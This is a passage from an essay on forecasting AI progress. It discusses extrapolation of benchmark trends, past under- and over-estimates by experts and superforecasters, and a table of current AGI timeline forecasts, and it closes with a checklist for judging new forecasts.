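An extrapolation is safer when it measures the thing it predicts, extends a long series by a short distance and comes with a reason why progress should continue. In METR's measurements, task length has grown from three and a half minutes to 16 hours, which is about eight doublings. Predicting one more doubling, to 32 hours, is fairly cautious. Predicting tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours means extending the series by about seven doublings from 16 hours. It also means assuming that year-long tasks pose no new difficulties, such as having to notice months later that a decision was a mistake.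 Longer tasks may well need only more of what has worked so far, but the existing measurements can't establish that.

People can also go wrong by extrapolating slow progress. When MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, appeared in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them. Its creators saw that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms, not just larger models. Seventeen months later the best model solved 50%. They may have been right about the algorithms, since researchers had improved their methods as well as their models, but anyone who used the slow trend to predict when progress would come was badly wrong.

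### Forecasts that were too slow

Professional forecasters misjudged progress on MATH too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning, organised a contest for superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they expected the best score on MATH in June 2022 to be about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected 57% on MMLU, where the result was 68%. Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower. A year later he made new forecasts for both tests, and the results fell near the middle of his range. Forecasters of human-level AI don't get a clear result after twelve months, as he did.

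Grace's surveys show how a group can look accurate and then fail. In 2016, her 352 experts predicted dates for 32 specific achievements, such as writing a high school history essay. Of the ones Alexander could score, the experts' dates were too early for six and too late for six. Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with mostly different experts. This time, nine achievements came sooner than they expected and none came later. They predicted 2027 for a machine that could win the World Series of Poker, though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and, in the opinion of Alexander's judges, reached five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

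Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. Someone who thinks of essay-writing as "hard but not impossible" might say six or seven years no matter when they are asked. That answer was about right in 2016 but far too long in 2022. The typical predicted date moved three years later over that period, halfway between the six years expected if respondents always gave the same number of years and the zero expected if they kept to the same date. If Alexander is right, the 2016 predictions did well partly by luck.

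Some people went wrong by refusing to guess. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. He meant this as an admission of ignorance, but in *On being wrong about AI* he writes that in practice he had demanded evidence from people who expected great change and not from those who expected little. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, commented below the post that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he hadn't foreseen the AI boom.

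The pattern seems to have continued. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. Its 2026 publication *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

But forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks don't necessarily underestimate it elsewhere. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 questions that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, had answered for prizes. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, their answers had no bias in either direction. Prieto doubted that all of these measures were relevant, since one concerned supercomputers that rarely run AI.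 Still, a person could expect machines to keep beating forecasts on tests while offices and hospitals change more slowly than the test scores suggest.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Current forecasts differ by many years, partly because they concern different things. Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can do well on a university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The harder one's requirements include answering expert questions in any subject and assembling a model from instructions. Both also require the system to pass for a person in conversation.

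The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher standard for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of rapid AI progress, have kept a record of their own forecast dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives 2070 as Kokotajlo's first forecast, made in 2018. His group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described machines overtaking people within a few years.

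| Forecaster | Capability | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI, easier question | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI, harder question | October 2032 |
| Lifland, November 2025 | AGI | 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

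The dates span 22 years, but the first and last are compatible, because a system might pass the easier Metaculus test long before it outperformed most lawyers, accountants and engineers. The Institute's dates are also later than they look, because its experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. A person who held both of their median views would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

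Companies' announcements of their goals are partly forecasts and partly promises, like the milestones in MIT's proposals to ARPA. For example, OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Checks for a new forecast

The old cases suggest some questions to ask about a new forecast, whether it is fast or slow.

1. **Did the person say it, and in what context?** Armstrong and Sotala's database includes Darrach's article, whose best-known forecast Minsky said he never made.
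2. **Would people who disagree about the forecast agree on whether it had come true?** ARPA's speech targets left the grammar open, so people could disagree about what Harpy had achieved by meeting them.
3. **Who chose the test?** SAM did well on stories its builders had prepared for. FRUMP, reading whatever came over the news wire, reported that a living designer of girdles had been killed.
4. **Does the score cover the hard part?** In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs came close to people at finding names and dates, but not at working out what had happened.
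5. **Does the date depend on one method?** Lenat's did, and Cyc's failure to learn by reading left him with no way to meet it. A forecaster who expects larger language models to be enough should say what happens to the date if they aren't.
6. **What would prove it wrong?** Nobody alive today will be able to refute McCarthy's "five to 500 years". Benzon's private guess of twenty years was at least clear enough to fail.
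7. **How has the forecaster's date moved, and why?** Good's moved back sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. Lifland moved his from 2032 to 2031, then to 2033 and 2035, all within a year, but he gave a reason each time, including corrections to his group's model. Frequent changes show that a date is uncertain, and published reasons let other people judge whether the latest one is better.
8. **Has anyone asked the same of people who expect little change?** In summer 2022, "not for several years" sounded like the cautious answer to when a machine would give good answers to open-ended questions. ChatGPT was three months away.
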